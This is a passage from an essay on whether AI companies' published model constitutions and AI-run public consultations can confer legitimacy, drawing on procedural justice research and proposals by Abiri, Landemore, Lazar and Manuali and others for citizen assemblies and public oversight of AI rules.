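3. So an authority can win acceptance while keeping all its power, and acceptance is poor evidence that it has shared any.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students valued being heard even about a goal that was already final, which supports the first premise, at least for perceived fairness. They warned that the effect could be greater when an authority hides that people's views make no difference. A study of 996 people who had lost their jobs supports the second premise. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had thought they were treated honestly and respectfully, because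 fewer would have brought claims.

The objection is weaker if procedure has little effect on acceptance. In the Swedish experiments, a better procedure typically raised acceptance far less than a preferred outcome did. A consultation that raises acceptance so little cannot pacify many people. But an organiser might still think a small effect worth having if it costs almost nothing.

Some people are also less swayed by fair treatment than others. In a survey of union members, those who felt treated fairly were generally more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions, except for those who identified strongly with their ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Fair treatment by an AI company may likewise not make people who feel no tie to the company more willing to accept its rules.

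### Does skilled listening make pacification easier?

The judge had to spend time on one woman, while an AI interviewer can listen to tens of thousands of people in a week. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an AI interview made people feel much more heard even though the researchers had fixed every decision in advance, and a dishonest company could use the same method.

A good listener also makes participants' ratings less informative about whether a consultation was genuine. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have used people's views or ignored them. With ordinary facilitators, 80% of genuine consultations and 40% of shams get good ratings, so a good rating raises the chance that the consultation was genuine from 50% to 67% (0.80 ÷ 1.20). If a skilled AI interviewer increases those figures to 95% and 90%, a good rating raises the chance only to 51% (0.95 ÷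 1.85). These numbers are invented, but ratings become less informative whenever an interviewer improves the ratings of shams more than those of genuine consultations.

AI also makes shams easier to expose. The judge's performance probably left little for anyone to check, but an AI-run consultation produces transcripts that an outsider can compare with the final rule. This helps only if the organiser, which holds the transcripts, has to share them.

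### When are perceptions good evidence?

Defenders of procedural justice can reply that people often notice real differences in fairness. In a study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students rated the procedure fairer when they spoke before the decision than when they spoke after it. In research by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair even when the trial had been fair.

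But people can also miss important faults in a procedure. Thibaut and Walker found that people preferred adversary trials, even though in their experiments these trials gave a more distorted picture of the available facts than investigation by a neutral third party. People have also given a human judge as much credit for briefly reviewing an algorithm's advice as for reviewing it thoroughly. They seem better at noticing how an authority treats them than at judging work they cannot see, and they cannot see much of the work in an AI-run consultation.

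MacCoun thinks researchers can study this question without deciding what is fair. They can compare people's beliefs about a procedure with what it does. For a consultation, researchers could ask participants how much influence they think they had, then have independent reviewers trace changes in the draft to participants' input. If participants in the most influential consultations report the most influence, their reports are useful evidence of actual influence.

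The timing of the questions matters too. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance cared about getting the best result, but afterwards judged it by how they had been treated. MacCoun suspects that some people adjust their standards so they can accept what happened. An organiser that surveys participants only at the end may therefore win approval for treating them politely, even if they had originally wanted influence over the result.

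A perfect survey could show that the company ran an honest consultation, but not that either the company or the people it consulted had the right to decide the rules.

### Why publishing a constitution does not authorise it

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks AI companies lack that right. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls Claude's constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind, but denies that thoughtfulness or openness gives it authority. The argument runs roughly as follows:

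1. The rules for a widely used AI model exercise power over the public.
2. Power over the public needs the public's authorisation.
3. Publishing the rules tells people what a company has decided, but gives them no part in the decision.
4. So publication does not authorise the rules.
5. The public could authorise them by drafting or approving them through its own institutions.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, identifies two deficits that stand in the way of legitimate AI. One is the opacity deficit, which means that people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions, either in general or in a particular case. If the invented company publishes its clause, users can read the general rule. But a user whom the assistant reports to the police cannot learn from the clause why the model thought the evidence was strong.

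The political community deficit is AI's lack of roots in any society. Judges and officials belong to a community that can argue with them by appealing to shared norms, while a model relies on statistical patterns. A company worsens the deficit when it writes one set of values for users in dozens of countries. Like Beetham, Abiri asks whether an authority fits the values of the people it governs, so approval in a survey would not be enough to make it legitimate.

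Abiri's remedy is for the public in each jurisdiction to write a constitution for AI through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would require developers, or give them strong incentives, to train their most advanced models on this constitution. Public "AI courts" would decide example cases to show what the principles mean, and developers would also use these cases in training. An AI-run consultation could contribute to the drafting, but the constitution's authority would come from the public body that adopted it.

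Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power in society and that training on a constitution works as its developers say. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, so the second assumption could fail, and the public might authorise one set of rules and get a model that follows another.

A defender of the companies could also reject the second premise. Newspaper editors influence what millions of people know, yet few people think the public must approve their editorial policy. Elected governments pass laws that limit what newspapers can do and leave other editorial decisions to the editors. Abiri needs to show that an AI model is more like a public authority than like a newspaper. That is easier to show for a model that helps a government decide who gets benefits than for one that recommends recipes.

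Military use is Abiri's most persuasive example. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for this but points out that the limits came from a contract and depended on one company's resolve, and argues that legislatures and treaties should set them instead.

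Publishing the rules still has value because, as Carlsmith argues, it lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes, choose between AI systems and hold a company to account. These are good reasons to publish, but a company that publishes its rules can still ignore its critics. Abiri also worries that a thorough document closes off public debate by seeming to settle open questions. This worry is less convincing, because a detailed text gives critics more to dispute, as Abiri's own article shows.

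### Can a flawed consultation start a legitimate process?

Drafting a constitution in every jurisdiction would take years. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, would start at once with weaker tools. Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, still thinks the best option is the one Landemore, Audrey Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed earlier, in which many countries hold in-person deliberations that lead to a global citizens' assembly. In case AI advances too fast for that, Landemore proposes three stages:

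1. Within months, the big companies' chatbots ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. Models turn the answers into an interim draft, with results by region so that disagreements stay visible.
2. People discuss the issues with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct both the recommendations and the reasons for them.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

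Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity. But men wrote most early democratic constitutions and left women out, and later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them away.

The analogy shows that a legitimate process can have an unfair start, but the start was still unfair. The corrections were also slow. American women had no nationwide guarantee of the vote until more than 130 years after the US Constitution was ratified. Landemore wants to hurry because there may be only a few years left to influence AI, but the later stages are least likely to happen when time is that short, and the interim draft could then become the final one.

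An AI-run consultation may also produce rules that no one has to obey. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), a University of Southampton white paper, warns that earlier enthusiasts for technology tried to increase participation but paid little attention to the power structures that decide whether participation has consequences. Collecting a billion answers through a chatbot would greatly increase participation but might not change anything.

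*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project that built on vTaiwan, a scheme led by Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to bring public views into the country's political system. Participants voted on each other's short statements about AI. A language model summarised the arguments and grouped similar ones, and another tool placed them on a map. This produced a list of priorities, and the organisers took one of them through a second round that ended in policy guidelines. The AI organised the discussion, but it worked from views that participants had stated and voted on themselves.

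Tang has since made the case for citizens' assemblies on AI in an interview with Kevin Frazier. In the introduction to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of what people think of particular proposals. Assemblies can show this in more detail. They also matter for normative legitimacy, because a person who has heard the other side's reasons gives better-informed consent than one who has answered a poll.

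### What can a machine in the middle damage?

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali doubt that better statements make for better democracy. They argue that whether AI supports six democratic values depends on the task it is used for. These values are equality, authorisation, participation, reconciling opponents, letting people change their minds, and making use of collective knowledge.

| AI's job | Main worry | Verdict |
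|---|---|---|
| Summarising | It may invent points, tilt the account or drop rare but important ones | Useful if accurate enough |
| Aggregating | The losing side cannot inspect how the model reached the result | Should not settle real conflicts |
| Representing people | They neither take part nor change through meeting opponents | Probably a bad idea |
| Facilitating | It may draw discussion online and away from face-to-face meetings | "Much more benign" |

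Critics' main objection concerns losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept a result. After a majority vote, people on the losing side can see how they lost and ask for a recount. If a language model writes the winning statement, they cannot retrace how it was produced, and another run might produce a different one. The statement may also be popular only because it is vague enough to hide the disagreement. So a text that most people like can still give the minority little reason to accept it.

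Part of this objection applies to the Habermas Machine. Its voting rule is public and anyone can check the arithmetic, but a model predicts the votes that select the first drafts. If people voted on the final text themselves, the losers could verify the result, though the model would still have chosen the options.

Lazar and Manuali also note that experiments put people in the position of jurors, calmly discussing matters that mostly do not affect them. They see little harm in consulting people this way about how chatbots should behave, and think equality and authorisation matter more when the state uses force. The invented clause falls somewhere between these cases, because a company writes it but a report from the assistant may lead the police to visit someone's home.

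The political theorist Nardine Alnemr argues in *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* that governing by algorithm gives people less voice and fewer chances to take part in civic life. On this view, even an AI that always produced the right policy would do harm, because citizens would stop governing themselves. The argument applies most clearly to AI representatives. An AI interviewer that gets a person to think hard about a rule for the first time might instead help that person take part in self-government.

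Alnemr also objects to summarising. In *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the facilitator Rob Weymouth, Alnemr says that statistical models represent the middle and miss the outliers, whereas a good forum tries to lift them up. The Scottish test supports this, because the British government's tool usually missed arguments that were not on its list of themes. But the bot that posted missing arguments in online discussions did what Alnemr wants a forum to do. AI can leave out unusual views or bring them in, depending on what its designers ask it to do.

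Summarising therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as facilitating. People in a discussion can object when a facilitator misstates their view, but they may never see the summary that goes to the decision-maker. Lazar and Manuali hold AI to a higher standard than human summarisers, partly because one model's bias can affect far more cases than one person's. Some of their evidence on accuracy is out of date, and the British tool now agrees with reviewers about as well as they agree with each other. Facilitating may also be less benign than they thought, since AI facilitators in the charity experiments changed where groups sent their money.

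### Is it circular for AI to help write the rules for AI?

If the invented company's assistant interviews people about its own rules, a model trained on the current rules helps gather the evidence for changing them. Some circularity is normal in politics, where parliaments amend the election laws under which their members won their seats. But voters can remove those members and courts can sometimes strike down the amendments, whereas nobody outside the company has to approve its clause.

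A simple calculation shows when the circle does lasting damage. Imagine a scale from 0 (the assistant never reports anyone) to 100 (it reports every suspicion). The current rule is at 20 and the public wants 60. The AI's account of public opinion gives some weight to the current rule, and may also have a fixed tilt against reporting:

new rule = 0.8 × what the public wants + 0.2 × current rule − tilt

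| Consultation | No tilt | Tilt of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 47 |
| Second | 58 | 52 |
| Third | 60 | 53 |
| After many more | 60 | 54 |

The old rule's influence fades as the company repeats the consultation, but the tilt never goes away. Using another company's model might remove the old rule's influence, but not a tilt that all the leading models share. An investigation by *The Economist*, which Landemore cites, found such tilts when it compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. Landemore suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control them all.

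The calculation also assumes that the public's wishes stay fixed at 60. If people form their opinions about AI while talking to AI, the model influences both sides of the comparison. This already happens in a small way. According to an editor's note, Landemore used Claude to brainstorm how the stages of the proposed consultation would fit together.

People do not have to remove AI from every step to break the circle. They need at least one step at which a body that no AI company controls can examine the evidence and refuse the result. Several proposals would provide one:

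- **A legislature or regulator.** Abiri would let one of these start and oversee the drafting. It could make the rules binding and has an electoral mandate, directly or indirectly, but only within its own borders. It might also write rules that suit the government, which is a serious risk when the government is itself a major user of AI.
- **A global citizens' assembly.** Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants one that is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would need someone else to enforce its decisions. In the earlier essay, Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process.
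- **Citizen boards.** Aytac, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with the authority to govern large platforms' algorithms. This would limit the companies' power without handing too much of it to governments. The idea would need adapting to AI models, and board members would need technical advice from people the companies do not pay.

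Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have already commissioned public deliberation projects, which Malkin and Alnemr review in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024). Alnemr thinks it would be exceptional for a global corporation to open up its decisions in earnest, and wants to know what concessions those in power will make.

The invented company could make such a concession by letting an independent assembly vote on the final wording of the clause. AI could still interview the 1,000 people and summarise their views, as long as assembly members could read the transcripts and question participants. The assembly would also need legal limits, because a majority could vote for a rule that endangers a minority, such as one that makes the assistant report people for their religion.

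The company and the assembly would have to agree in advance on what happens after a "no" vote. If the old clause stays in force, a company that likes it can keep proposing alternatives that the assembly is sure to reject.
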